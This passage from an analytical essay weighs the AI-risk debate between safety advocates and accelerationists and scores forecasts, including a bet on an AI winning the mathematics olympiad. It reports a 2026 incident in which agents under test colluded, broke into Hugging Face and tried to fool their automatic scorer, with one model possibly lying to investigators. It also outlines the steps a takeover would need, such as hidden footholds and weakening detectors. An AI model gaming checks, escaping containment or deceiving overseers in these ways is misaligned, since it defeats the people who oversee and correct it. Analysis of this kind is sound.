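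Critics outside both camps disliked the manifesto for other reasons. Andreessen denies being a utopian and calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". As Meyer (2023) complained in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, the first claim is hard to square with the manifesto's talk of zero prices and settled planets, and the second with its several paragraphs against socialism and universal basic income. The political scientist Henry Farrell counted 113 uses of "we believe". His essay *The Singularity is Nigh!*, first published in The Economist in 2023, describes accelerationists and rationalists as rival sects that both grew out of Vernor Vinge's essay on the singularity, and whose quarrel crowds out practical questions about power and transparency. Molly White goes further in Citation Needed's *Effective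 obfuscation*, treating both effective altruism and e/acc as "a thin philosophical veneer" on Silicon Valley's usual impulses. These criticisms may explain why the quarrel got so much attention, but they don't help anyone decide whether a more powerful AI would be safe.

### Techno-optimists with an exception

AI safety advocates reply to Andreessen that they agree with him about nearly everything except AI. They commonly favour vaccines and economic growth, as well as the nuclear power and genetic engineering that Yudkowsky and Soares praise, though many would also restrict work on viruses engineered to be more dangerous. Because they say this partly to win over people who like technology, evidence from a discussion among themselves is useful.

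In December 2022, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts published an essay called "Let's think about slowing down AI". She was writing for people who already thought AI might kill everyone, and she asked why so few of them had seriously considered not building it. Many thought that slowing AI was impossible, or would only hand the lead to somebody worse. Some thought it would be uncooperative towards AI researchers, and others found it too radical. Some were also uneasy about siding with people who oppose technology.

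Grace answered that choosing between technologies doesn't make anyone a Luddite. She argued that if someone expects a particular machine to destroy the world, leaving it out of their techno-utopia is about as Luddite as leaving out "radioactive toothpaste". She also thought restraint was much more common than her readers assumed, and listed valuable technologies that societies had slowed or largely declined to pursue, including nuclear power, human cloning, gene drives (genetic changes that spread through a wild population) and some kinds of vaccine research. She did not approve of every case, and listed them only to show that such restraint happens.

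The essay is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's account of a long campaign against technology. The people supposedly at the centre of that campaign still had to be persuaded, seven months after e/acc was founded to oppose them, that slowing one technology was worth discussing. The essay also supports Landau-Taylor's complaint that the advocates had spent years on good terms with the laboratories. It is better evidence of their attachment to technology than anything they wrote for a hostile audience.

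### Is the exception principled?

Anyone can claim to love technology except for the one under discussion. A principled exception for AI should follow from a rule that can be stated without mentioning AI, and that rule should sometimes give answers its supporters don't like.

Advocates usually say that people may develop a technology by trial and error if its failures are survivable, but not if the first serious failure could be global and permanent. Nuclear power passes this test because the Chernobyl accident, though dreadful, harmed one region and taught engineers a good deal. New vaccines pass because researchers test them on a few people before giving them to millions. Research that makes a virus more contagious may not pass, whatever the researchers hope to learn.

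Two facts suggest that advocates did not invent the rule to justify a dislike of AI. Bostrom had already written in 2002 that trial and error cannot work against existential risks, and he applied this to nanotechnology and biological weapons as well as AI. In the same paper he wanted superintelligence sooner, so he plainly wasn't looking for an excuse to stop it. The rule also gives some answers that opponents of AI would not welcome. It provides no reason to restrict a chatbot that gives bad legal advice or an image generator that puts illustrators out of work, since people can notice those harms and correct them. (There may be other reasons to restrict them.)

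Whether superintelligence falls under the rule remains open. Bayeslord's "reliability engineering" depends on researchers learning to make AI safe by studying early systems, as Ben Goertzel also expects them to. Yudkowsky expects lessons from weak systems to fail once a system can deceive or overpower the people studying it. Both sides could fully accept the rule and still disagree about AI. The charge of special pleading is therefore misplaced as an objection to the rule, but it is a fair warning about the safety advocates' factual claim, for which they have no direct evidence because nobody has built a superintelligence.

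Accelerationists reply, with good historical grounds, that people have treated every technology they feared as an exception. Andreessen writes that the precautionary principle would have stopped nearly all progress since fire, and his patron saints include an account that collects old panics about new inventions. Accelerationists ask why anyone should believe such fears now, when people were wrong about railways, novels and electricity.

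The relevant comparisons are with technologies that well-informed people thought could exterminate humanity, which excludes most fears about novels. There are few such technologies, but nuclear weapons and nanotechnology are among them. At twenty, Yudkowsky treated nanotechnology as an exception to his optimism about technology, as he now treats superintelligence. The nanotechnology case counts in the accelerationists' favour, because the world-destroying machinery he feared has still not arrived.

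Even a perfect record of false alarms would be less reassuring than it seems. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives a probability of $1/(n+2)$ after $n$ failures. After ten false alarms, the eleventh would therefore have about one chance in twelve of being right. That may well be too high, because the rule starts by treating every possible frequency of disaster as equally likely. After a hundred false alarms, the estimate falls to about one per cent. But nobody would be around to record a correct alarm about extinction, so survivors would see only false alarms however dangerous the past had been. Near misses and smaller disasters are better evidence because people survive to record them, and there have been several near misses with nuclear weapons.

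The accelerationists' history is more damaging on nuclear power, because Yudkowsky, Soares and many of their allies agree that governments regulated it far too heavily. By their own account, a reasonable fear about a dangerous technology led to decades of controls that blocked something good. They want governments to build another such system, so they ought to be able to explain what would make it stop in the right place. A rule about irreversible harm can define where regulators should stop, but it can't make them obey it. However, if regulators held back a useful technology for fifty years, that counts against the accelerationist claim that holding back a technology is impossible.

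### Different readings of the same history

This argument is partly about how to read the past. Mark Fisher and John Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, attribute most disagreement about AI's future to the same issue. They divide people into "transformationalists", who expect artificial general intelligence to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it will. They argue that the two groups differ less over the technology than over three questions that science can't settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it makes sense to forecast, and whether innovation speeds up or runs into obstacles.

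They describe the last of these as a race between innovations and bottlenecks. Growth accelerates towards a singularity if each innovation makes the next one easier, and stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster than ideas. Ray Kurzweil thinks each technology follows an S-curve, levelling off as a steeper one takes over, and that together these curves produce exponential growth. His critic Theodore Modis thinks the whole series is probably one larger S-curve that will flatten too. Neither side's evidence is decisive. Economists have estimated that the productivity of research halves about every thirteen years, which seems to count against Kurzweil's view. But Modis once fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent, whereas Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 per cent.

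Andreessen, Verdon and Yudkowsky are all transformationalists by this definition. Fisher and Severini deliberately set aside whether AGI would help or harm people, so their approach explains the three men's distance from the sceptics better than it explains the quarrel among them, though it does extend to that quarrel. Andreessen sees a history of technology in which the alarms were false and the people who ignored them made everyone rich. Grace and Yudkowsky can accept nearly all of that history and add that it went well because people survived their mistakes and corrected them. More facts about earlier technologies will not decide between these readings, because they differ over whether AI resembles those technologies in this respect.

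Fisher and Severini also report a simpler explanation from Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks techno-utopians and techno-pessimists differ in temperament and attributes his own fears to being "mildly depressed". This may be true of Hinton, but it can't explain Verdon, who says he started a cheerful movement to get away from nihilism, or Yudkowsky, who was once hopeful about one technology while dreading another.

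Talk of two camps also obscures how many separate questions people disagree about. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) make this point in *Views on AI aren't binary*, mainly about a different pair, the researchers who study AI's present harms and those who study the possible loss of control over it, but it applies here too. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether freely available models are dangerous, how much influence anyone has over technology's course, and whether AI companies benefit from talk of extinction. Someone's answer to one of these questions doesn't determine their answers to the others. Bristow and colleagues warn that when people divide into camps anyway, each side can more easily caricature the other, and there are fewer "surprising validators", people whose views cut across the camps and who can help each side understand the other.

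### Between the camps, and against one of them

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was one such person. In "My techno-optimism", published in November 2023, six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto, he agreed that technology had been overwhelmingly good and that delaying it usually leads to deaths. But he thought AI was different enough from earlier inventions to need unusual care. He proposed "d/acc", in which the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. It means speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as vaccines, secure software and tools for checking information, and preferring those that don't require anyone to run the world. He also favoured AI that extends what people can do over AI that replaces them.

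This adds a libertarian's suspicion of central control to Bostrom's differential technological development, and it shares the older idea's main difficulty, which is that it's often hard to know in advance what counts as defensive. Bostrom once counted superintelligence as protective, and training from human feedback helped to sell chatbots as well as make them safer. The approach works best where the protective use is fairly distinct. Better ventilation, for example, protects against airborne disease but is of no use to an attacker.

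Buterin later moved closer to the advocates on the question of a pause. In January 2025 he considered what to do if superintelligence arrived before defences were ready. He preferred to start with legal liability for harm done by AI. If that proved insufficient, he was prepared to support a "soft pause", using controls built into industrial-scale AI hardware that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. This was a larger intervention than the 2023 letter had asked for, and e/acc's founders could hardly call Buterin an enemy of technology. He still saw a role for defence. In July 2025 he criticised *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of takeover by AI, for depicting rapid growth in the attackers' abilities while everyone else's defences barely improved.

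Jason Crawford rejects both camps more directly. He leads the Roots of Progress Institute, part of a movement for the study of progress that grew out of a 2019 article by the economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison. Late in 2023 he argued that neither effective altruism nor e/acc was what people needed to build the future. He had earlier called himself a "solutionist" to distinguish himself from optimists who assume that problems will solve themselves and pessimists who assume that nobody can solve them. Crawford judges progress by what it does for human beings, so he rejects appeals to the will of the universe. He also regards safety as part of progress. Flying became safe because generations of engineers worked on it while aircraft kept flying. This view is attractive for most technologies, but it doesn't settle the dispute over AI, because aviation's engineers could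 learn from crashes and safety advocates fear that an AI catastrophe might leave no chance to do so.

In 2023 Max More, the philosopher who had written the extropians' principles, published essays against what he called AI "doomerism", aimed largely at people who had once been on his mailing list, especially Yudkowsky. He largely repeated the case he had made against Bill Joy in 2000, and he also thought that the powers governments would need to enforce a halt to AI development are inherently dangerous. More can fairly say that it was Yudkowsky who had changed his position. But More had conceded in his reply to Joy that "runaway" superintelligence needed more thought, and the former allies he was now attacking had spent much of the time since then focused almost entirely on that problem.

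## 2022–2026: how the forecasts turned out

By 2023 Max More and Eliezer Yudkowsky had been predicting the future of technology for more than twenty-five years, long enough for events to have tested some predictions of this kind. Some forecasts are about how soon and how suddenly AI will reach a given ability. Others are about misbehaviour, where AI systems do things their makers neither asked for nor wanted. The most famous forecast is that superintelligence will kill everyone. Events up to the autumn of 2026 allow a rough assessment of the forecasts about speed and misbehaviour, but no assessment of the one about extinction.

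### Garfinkel's audit

In spring 2022 Yudkowsky wrote in his essay "Death with Dignity" that humanity was almost certain to lose to AI. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, thought many readers were adopting this view out of respect for Yudkowsky, since the essay gave hardly any new arguments for it. In June he published *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a list of forecasts that he thought should make people wary of taking Yudkowsky's probabilities on trust. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

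Two forecasts on the list had clearly failed. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that the nanotechnology he feared would arrive "no later than 2010". In 2001 he expected his institute's own AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute was then promoting Flare, a new programming language meant to help it write such an AI. In Garfinkel's view, little of the institute's technical work from those years has proved useful.

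Garfinkel expected a third forecast to fail as well, one Yudkowsky made in his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", a self-improving AI that needed little computing power and was written by a small team with a few deep insights. Hanson asked about economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in a week. Yudkowsky thought that was plausible only at the very end, after some years of ordinary work and a first jump of two to six orders of magnitude.

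AI has since advanced through huge amounts of computing power and data, at several rival companies at once. Hanson had told Yudkowsky that he was underrating computing power and data, so on this point the debate now looks better for Hanson. But Hanson didn't foresee deep learning either, and he praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by writing it out by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel also thought some of Yudkowsky's other views in the debate were more reasonable than Hanson's. Powerful AI has not come from a small team in a basement, as Yudkowsky's scenario had it, but a sudden jump in ability could still happen at a large company.

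Garfinkel concluded from these cases that Yudkowsky had held some dramatic and confident belief about technology at each stage of his career, and that the beliefs events had tested were wrong. The nanotechnology forecast seemed especially relevant because it closely resembled the current one about AI. But Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked", wrote that a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky, and gave himself about a 50 per cent chance of wanting to correct something. After the discussion, he added that he had used the first examples that came to mind, and conceded that they didn't do enough to support his conclusion about how much weight Yudkowsky's estimates deserve.

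Yudkowsky's defenders objected mostly to the use of old material. He was about twenty in 1999, and his website tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. One defender compared using it against him to digging up someone's high-school essay. Garfinkel rejected the comparison because very few students conclude that a technology will kill everyone within about a decade and then found an organisation to deal with it. Another reader pointed out that a prediction stays on the record even if its author later disowns it.

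Yudkowsky's disowning of his early forecast would matter more if he had identified the error that produced it. Garfinkel thought he hadn't, and Yudkowsky's 2008 posts about his youthful errors mostly explain why he took so long to worry about AI, not why his dates were wrong. He later acknowledged the problem briefly in an essay written partly as a dialogue, where he made fun of his 1999 dates and noted that the "teenaged futurist" had not even attached probabilities to them.

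Yudkowsky does not always expect things too soon. A colleague who later joined his institute guessed that around 2010 to 2014 he expected advanced AI later than most effective altruists who worried about it, and recalled that he had expected computers to take longer to win at Go than another researcher did. The charge that he is overconfident has better support, and some of his admirers accept it. One commenter thought that from about 2004 to 2014 there was nobody better to listen to about AI risk, but in the same comment called him overconfident "not just now but historically".

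Another commenter argued that most people with cleaner records have never made a big claim, and that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for original thinkers. Garfinkel replied that being original and giving reliable probabilities are different abilities, which seems right. In 2004, Yudkowsky was worth reading for important arguments about AI, but someone who wanted to know whether the risk was 5 per cent or 99 per cent had no comparable reason to prefer his number.

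### The mathematics olympiad

Forecasters can be scored only on probabilities they stated in advance for events with clear terms, not on a list of failures chosen afterwards. Yudkowsky has given few such probabilities, and has said that naming particular years for AI is bad for one's thinking. But in November 2021 he and Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who helped develop RLHF, gave probabilities that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six seven-point problems over two days.

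*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave 8 per cent to an AI winning gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad up to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. Christiano also gave 4 per cent to an AI solving the hardest problem. They borrowed most of their terms from an existing challenge, which also required the AI's makers to release it as open source before the contest. Yudkowsky dismissed this condition as a foolish obstacle and kept his estimate for an AI having the ability by the end of 2025.

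Before the 2025 contest, Christiano commented on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* to explain how he would judge the result. The developers had to finish the system before the contest and give it four and a half hours for each day's problems. The system could write its proofs in ordinary prose. He would not count partial credit, but he would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible.

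That July, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 of the 42 points, enough for gold, in a statement the programmer Simon Willison copied onto his blog. Google also had a gold-level result. OpenAI did not plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months, so its model did not meet the original challenge's open-source rule, but neither forecaster was insisting on that rule. According to a comment under Christiano's post, he confirmed the result and the market resolved to "yes".

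A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Christiano's score comes first here and Yudkowsky's second:

$$(1-0.08)^2 \approx 0.85 \qquad (1-0.16)^2 \approx 0.71$$

Anyone who had said 50 per cent without thinking about it would have scored 0.25. Both men did badly, then, and Yudkowsky did less badly. (He said "at least" 16 per cent, so 0.71 is the most he can be charged with.)

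Yudkowsky gave the event twice the probability that Christiano did, so a reader who had thought the two equally likely to be the better guide should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, while one who had favoured Christiano by 4 to 1 should still favour him by 2 to 1. If no AI had won, the result would have favoured Christiano by 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1.

Even 2 to 1 probably overstates how strongly the result favours Yudkowsky over Christiano. Christiano wrote that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, and that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much either way. He had spent a while looking at past problems and medal thresholds, and Yudkowsky had done less. One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16 per cent. If so, the result favours Yudkowsky over Christiano but not over the field. Both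 men worry about AI, so the result can't settle the disagreement between people who worry about it and people who don't.

The 2025 result was also narrower than "gold" suggests. *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, points out that the five problems the systems solved were comparatively easy that year. The systems failed to solve the sixth, which was very hard, much as Christiano had expected when he put the chance of AI solving the hardest problem at 4 per cent. He had said in advance that a gold that included the hardest problem would raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 per cent to perhaps 40, and that an easy gold would raise it by less.

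### Forecasters who expected slower progress

Many other forecasters shared Christiano's doubts. In November 2021, Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, gave the olympiad challenge about an 8 per cent chance of falling by 2025, with a median date of 2039. That forecast was for the strict version of the challenge, so it isn't exactly comparable, but fourteen years is a large error. A copy of the prediction market from shortly before the 2025 olympiad papers shows a 45 per cent chance of gold, so its traders, who bet play money, still thought gold slightly less likely than not.

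A trader on the same market had linked to an earlier case in which forecasters on the site Hypermind greatly underestimated how much AI's scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, would improve in the first year. Christiano reported in 2025 that public progress in mathematics over four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

These panels were not drawn particularly from optimists or pessimists about AI's dangers, and they erred in the same direction. The results therefore favor people who said that AI would arrive faster than mainstream opinion expected. This supports safety advocates only on speed, and it supports accelerationists equally, since they also expected rapid progress. Mathematics contests may also overstate AI's abilities, because their problems are short and have answers that are easy to check, unlike most paid work.

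### The Hugging Face incident

Evidence about misbehaviour came in July 2026 from an OpenAI test of how well its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, could find ways into software. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI let three outside investigators study what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the research nonprofit METR, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, rather than to find the answers. Mistakes in the test had made many of their tasks impossible to complete honestly. The investigators based their conclusion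 largely on the agents' written reasoning, which was so long that they needed an AI to search it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported that this AI was one of the models involved in the break-in, and that the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them.

The finding fits a warning Yudkowsky and others had made for years, that an AI trained to achieve a result may achieve the measurable version of it by means its makers would never have approved. The incident also fits the related idea of instrumental convergence, that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as gaining information and access, and avoiding interference. An agent can take these steps because they help with its task, without hating anyone.

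Arbital, an online encyclopaedia that Yudkowsky is thought to have mostly written, predicted that such behaviour should arise naturally once an AI understood that it was an AI, running on a computer and surrounded by programmers. A critic once objected that chatbots already seemed to know all this about themselves, yet they let people switch them off or retrain them without resisting. This was a good objection for some time. It is considerably weaker now, though the agents of July 2026 were pursuing a test score and not their own survival.

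The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called the findings "exactly what has been predicted". This is mostly fair in substance, but the predictions had no dates or probabilities, so nobody can give them a score like the one for the olympiad, and an undated warning can hardly ever be proved wrong. The details also differ, since the hack involved many agents at a large company, working together because many of them were stuck, whereas the old story had one brilliant program escaping from a basement.

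Some critics disliked how people described the incident. In an article published by VUB, a university in Brussels, Professor Ann Dooms complained about a podcaster who had spoken of successive "AI civilisations" and acts of self-sacrifice. A commenter on an effective altruist forum suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their task. This usefully corrects the more excited accounts but isn't very reassuring, because the original warnings were about AI trying too hard to complete a task.

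### Why it doesn't confirm extinction

In *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, Pueyo argues that because the "doomers" correctly predicted that an AI would try to get out of its test environment and succeed, their other predictions have become more likely. These include the prediction that AI systems will eventually copy themselves across the internet and try to neutralise humans. Many readers drew the same inference.

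The direction of this inference is right. How far it goes depends on what other views would have predicted. Suppose someone divides their belief among three views of AI, and then asks how likely each view made an incident like this one by 2026. The numbers are invented:

| View | Belief before | Chance of such an incident | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only does what people tell it to do | 40% | 5% | 5% |
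| AI misbehaves, but people can contain and correct it | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| AI misbehaves and will eventually take over | 10% | 80% | 20% |

The chance of a takeover has doubled, but almost entirely because the first view, that AI agents can't act outside their instructions, has become much less likely. The view that gains the most probability is that AI misbehaves and people can deal with it. Someone who had never believed the first view would raise their estimate of a takeover only from about 17 per cent to 21 per cent. The incident is therefore strong evidence against the first view, but weak evidence in the argument between Yudkowsky and those who, like Ben Goertzel, expect researchers to learn from early failures.

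Several things would also have to happen after July 2026 before AI could cause human extinction. The agents' activity fell off within days, after many of their runs had ended. They were trying to deceive an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Nothing in METR's account suggests that they were trying to harm anyone. The incident may also show more about whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to contain the agents than about whether companies can contain AI. One forum commenter asked what was stopping OpenAI from running the tests on machines with no connection to anything else.

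Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, takes a much darker view. In her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that compared with the cheating by AI known six months earlier, the incident felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her figure is an estimate of how far events have moved toward a takeover, not how likely one is. By her account, agents would still have to establish a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, draw newer and more capable models into it, and weaken the systems meant to detect them. The company would have to keep handing them work until they controlled its operations, and governments and armed forces would have to become dependent on the same systems.

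Each step is conceivable, and Cotra has seen more of the evidence than almost anyone. But at each step, people might notice or the agents might fail, so seeing the first part of the sequence is weak evidence that the last part will follow.

### The other side's forecasts

Sceptics and accelerationists have made forecasts too, and they deserve the same test. The examples here are as cherry-picked as Garfinkel's.

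Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, is sceptical of language models. In a podcast interview in January 2022, he said that no language model, however powerful, would ever learn from text, for example, that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering questions about this example. His broader claim, that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, came with no deadline and is still unresolved.

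In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". As a forecast of the speed of progress over the next four years, the title was badly wrong. But in December 2022 he correctly predicted that GPT-4 would still make things up and be hard to control. The sceptics' forecasts about speed and misbehaviour should therefore be judged separately too.

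titotal, a pseudonymous sceptic on an effective altruist forum, thought that language models were poor at general reasoning and that their progress seemed to be slowing as they ran out of public data. titotal wrote this down partly "for future vindication", which is a good reason to write a forecast down. It hasn't been vindicated by the olympiad, where the gold medals went to language models solving unfamiliar problems.

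Marc Andreessen's forecasts are harder to check. He expects AI to save a great many lives, but in 2023 he gave no dates. In an essay that June, he argued that AI is mathematics and code, "controlled by people", and that the idea of it deciding to kill humanity is a category error, because it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He can still say that the agents of July 2026 were not alive, but they didn't need to be alive to be outside anyone's control for several days. On misbehaviour, the advocates' record is clearly better than Andreessen's.

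Some people doubt that the incident happened. In *Going rogue*, Olle Häggström worries about communities so sure that AI agents can't act outside their users' intentions that they now say "it’s all just lies". He also notes that Anthropic has admitted to three similar incidents of its own, the earliest in April 2026, so a single company's bad luck or publicity can't explain them all.

### What could count as evidence on extinction

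Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for more to bet on, particularly something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano didn't, so that Yudkowsky could also take a risk. They found no clear disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days". Yudkowsky named some events that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before any catastrophe. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but saw that Yudkowsky would struggle to win before 2045 unless the world ended, which would leave Yudkowsky little time to spend the money.

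This partly supports Barnett and colleagues' complaint that stories of doom can't be tested, though any prediction of extinction has the same problem. The closest to a tested case is Yudkowsky's early forecast about nanotechnology, and only its timing proved wrong. Nobody knows whether he was right about what people would do with the technology.

Surviving a few more years would be only weak evidence about the risk of extinction. Suppose one forecaster gives a 95 per cent chance of extinction over the next twenty years, spread evenly, and another gives 5 per cent. After one year of survival, the evidence favours the second by about 1.05 to 1. After ten years, it favours the second by 0.975 to 0.525, or about 1.9 to 1, slightly less than the evidence in Yudkowsky's favour from one mathematics contest. Years in which nobody has built superintelligence don't count against Yudkowsky's actual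 forecast at all.

We can learn more from forecasts about intermediate steps. At the end of August 2026, Cotra wrote that within six months, or by around the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up the kind of hidden presence inside an AI company that she fears. A company could check this by having agents attempt it under controlled conditions. If it only waited to see whether they did it on their own, finding nothing would be hard to interpret, because the presence is supposed to be hidden.

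## 2023–2026: one movement or several?

People who fear AI have made forecasts too different to judge as a group. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres nevertheless see most of these people as one movement, which they say includes the accelerationists. Employees of AI companies face nearly the opposite accusation, that they contradict themselves by warning of extinction while building what they warn about. Critics who make either charge treat many people as if they held a single set of beliefs.

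### The case for one family

Gebru and Torres published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in the journal First Monday in April 2024, about a year after they began using the acronym. They wanted to explain how artificial general intelligence became a goal of so much AI research. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism, for which Ben Goertzel wrote a manifesto, is the hope that humans will merge with their technology, upload their minds to computers and spread through space.

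Their argument starts with the people who shaped several of the seven ideologies. Yudkowsky, for instance, went from the extropians' mailing list to founding the rationalist community. In the Truthdig essay that explained the TESCREAL acronym to general readers, Torres compares the ideologies to suburbs that have sprawled into each other, with no clear borders. Each new one grew out of earlier ones. Torres describes effective altruism as what happens when rationalists turn to ethics, but that leaves out its separate beginnings in work on global poverty.

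Torres thinks that accelerationists and "doomers" both look forward to immortality, abundance and a posthuman civilisation of trillions among the stars, and that both see superintelligence as the most direct way there. Accelerationists think it is safe to go ahead, while "doomers" are afraid of losing that utopia.

Gebru and Torres then trace the vision to eugenics, the project of improving humanity by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres calls transhumanism "liberal eugenics", which usually means letting parents, rather than the state, choose children's traits. According to Gebru's institute, DAIR, she and Torres argue that the eugenicists' racism, classism and ableism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that the movement uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

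They conclude that the opposing sides in the dispute over AI belong to the same ideological family. Torres concedes that Microsoft and Google also want profits, but considers the ideology "no less integral" to the AI race. In its digest of the paper, Globaia cautions that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views described, and that many people working on AI are unaware of any connection. This claim is more modest than those Torres usually makes in articles for the public.

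### The eugenics claim

Intellectual ancestry alone is weak evidence. Ronald Fisher, whose theorem e/acc's founders borrowed, was a committed eugenicist. So was Karl Pearson, and the two men created much of modern statistics. Researchers who measure racial bias in AI routinely use their methods, and this doesn't make the results less valid. Gebru and Torres therefore need evidence that people in the movement still rank human beings as eugenicists did.

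Torres found an old email to the extropians' mailing list in which Nick Bostrom used a racial slur and claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Bostrom has repudiated the email, but Torres objects that he apologised for the slur without withdrawing the claim. Torres also cites a former effective altruist who told Vox that leaders had tested a scoring system for members that deducted points for an IQ below 120.

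Another of Torres's examples is weaker. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom included the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children until the species became "less brainy but more fertile". He added that IQ scores had been rising, and that human evolution was too slow for this to matter before other developments overtook it. But he also expected that parents would soon be able to select genes for intelligence, which is close to what Torres means by liberal eugenics.

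These examples show that some leading figures have held views about intelligence that many people find repugnant. But because a critic chose the examples, they can't show how common those views are. For the same reason, the handful of Yudkowsky's failed forecasts that Ben Garfinkel selected couldn't settle how much weight Yudkowsky's estimates deserve.

*Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), applies the argument to anti-Blackness and tries to measure its effects. Silva and Oduro also draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that the modern West treats the white, bourgeois man as if he were humanity itself. They expected safety research to leave out harm to Black people. To check, they had language models classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of all papers and overtook AI ethics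 in 2025. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Eleven per cent mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers.

Some of this follows from the definitions, as Silva and Oduro acknowledge. They instructed the models to count research on social bias as ethics unless it treated bias mainly as a problem of advanced AI. They therefore also looked at vocabulary, and found that of the 254 papers focused on race, only 3 described racial harm in the language of safety. Their most telling result is that even papers about safety tools used the language of ethics, including papers which found that attempts to filter out toxic language harm speakers of African American English. Researchers who build a safeguard have good reason to check whether it harms anyone, so one would expect safety research to cover such harms.

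The cause is harder to infer from the counts. Ethics papers rarely name Black communities either (1.8 per cent do), but at that rate about forty safety papers would have named them, so the gap is real. But Silva and Oduro coded mentions of race only in papers about safety or ethics. Without knowing how often ordinary machine-learning papers mention race, nobody can tell whether the gap comes from the safety movement's ancestry or from the habits of technical computer science.

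The catastrophes that advocates talk about are nearly missing from these papers too. Twenty-eight papers, or 1.3 per cent, were about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Most of the rest were about how models work inside, how to attack them or how to train them to behave. This suggests that the advocates' vision of the future doesn't determine what safety researchers publish, though much of the field's work never goes through these conferences.

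### What Yudkowsky and Soares want in the end

Torres's most detailed case against particular advocates is *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a Truthdig review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Torres argues that readers will take the book's title to mean that nobody should ever build superintelligence, when Yudkowsky and Soares only want people to wait. As evidence, Torres cites a footnote in a 2024 report by Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which says that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic", and that humanity should build them, "but only once we know how to do so safely".

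Torres also thinks the book relies on an unusual meaning of "extinction". Philosophers call it terminal extinction when our species dies out, and final extinction when it does so without leaving posthuman descendants. Someone who counts those descendants as "humanity" could watch the last *Homo sapiens* die without thinking humanity had gone extinct. Torres believes Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction.

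Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he was not worried about being replaced by a better organism, only "that the organism won't be better". In another conversation, he said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that care about each other and have fun, though he added that this is not the choice people face. He has also wondered whether, once transhuman children are possible, having an ordinary child would be like deliberately having a "very crippled child". Torres calls this outlook "digital eugenics" because it would replace the human species, whereas the older eugenics aimed to improve it.

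These remarks support Torres's argument better than anything about Huxley does. They also show that Yudkowsky changed his mind less than the usual story of his conversion suggests. At twenty, he thought dying in the creation of something better might be a goal worth sharing, and he apparently still does. But he once trusted almost any superintelligence to be better, and now he expects almost none to be. People who value the human species for its own sake have good reason not to let him decide what happens after the safety problem is solved.

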